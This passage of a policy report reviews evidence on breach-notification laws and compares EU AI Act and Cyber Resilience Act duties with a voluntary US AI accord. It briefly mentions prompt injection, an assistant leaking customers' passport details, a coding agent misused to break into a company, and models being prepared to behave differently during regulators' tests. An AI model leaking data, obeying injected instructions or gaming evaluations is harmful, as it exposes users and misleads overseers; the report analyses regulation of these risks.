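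That is a small share of all identity theft, but the laws could affect only part of it. Romanosky and colleagues note that corporate breaches caused up to 35 per cent of known cases. If the whole reduction came from those cases, the laws prevented at least 17 per cent of them. But the estimate isn't very stable. According to Schneier, an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2 per cent. Notification laws may also lead more victims to discover and report thefts, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

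Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* later evaluated the laws with FTC data going back to 2000, comparing each state that adopted a law with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. Kesari objects to treating all the laws as one policy. Some make firms notify regulators or credit agencies as well as consumers, some let individuals sue, and they differ on how likely harm must be before a firm has to tell anyone. Kesari sorts the laws by such features to find out when they work. A legislator who copies a breach law without attending to these details may not get the average result. The Kansas City Fed adds that firms may need oversight before they comply.

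The evidence applies best to the travel company whose assistant leaked passport details. The customers could respond to a notice much as earlier victims did, and the company would dislike sending it for the same reasons. The evidence applies less well to attacks on strangers, such as when someone misuses a coding agent to break into a company. Notifying that company wouldn't help it make the developer's next model harder to misuse. Firms also can't report attacks they haven't noticed. These studies counted thefts without separating the effect of better security from that of people's own precautions, so they can't show how much more firms spent on defence.

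### Binding rules and voluntary promises

The most relevant measures in Europe and the United States differ in whether anyone can enforce them, and when.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act: adversarial testing and security for the most advanced general-purpose models | Binding since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15: high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
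| EU AI Act, Article 15: AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Binding since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements for products | Applies from December 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with outside auditors promised by 31 December 2026 |

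Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. That wording lets a firm weigh the risk against the cost, as economists would want, but leaves open whose losses count. That will depend largely on technical standards that are still unfinished. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that, once the EU publishes the standards, a firm that follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. If the standards are weak, firms will have little legal reason to do more.

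The duties on developers took effect first. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a developer whose general-purpose model could cause harm on a large scale to attack its own model and document the results. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists incident reporting and adequate cybersecurity. The EU will therefore have rules for both developers and the firms that build high-risk systems, the combination that works best in Laufer and colleagues' model. But the testing is meant to find large-scale dangers, so a developer could comply and still leave most of the work of stopping ordinary prompt injection to deployers.

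The Commission began using its new powers in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 AI companies received requests for information. Some of the requests concerned model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

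Officials are also trying to depend less on what developers tell them. The European Commission is building its own test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). EU rules let it demand access to a model's source code and weights, the numbers the model learns in training. It can also make a developer switch off logs that would record the tests, which makes it harder to prepare a model for them. The Commission may not have enough people to do this. Agence Europe put the staff of its AI Office at 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety.

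The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software in general. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. Such reports could help when many products share a weakness, because authorities can warn other firms before attackers reach them. How the rule applies to machine learning is less clear. Every language model is open to prompt injection to some degree, so a developer may not know which successful attacks reveal a flaw it has to report. The Act also applies to products, and a model offered only as an online service may fall outside it. The full security requirements take effect in December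 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have the auditors in place by the end of the month and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials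 met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord could ease the race to release models, but it covers only six firms and none of the Chinese developers that compete with them. It also doesn't set a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so auditors have no outside benchmark for how strong a company's controls should be. They can still check that the controls work as intended, which might have caught the misconfigured test environment behind some of the 2026 break-ins. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so buyers may never see their findings.

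Existing American law applies alongside the accord. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertised security it didn't provide could face a penalty, even though the accord has none. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law.

It is too early to measure the effect of the accord or most of the European rules, but an earlier pledge gives some idea of what voluntary commitments achieve. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to test the security of their models internally and with outsiders. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review a year later that found the companies had made progress on cybersecurity and on testing their models by attacking them, but less on public reporting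 and on ways for outsiders to report problems. FedScoop adds that the companies might have made the same progress without the pledge. When it asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their promises, only some said they would.
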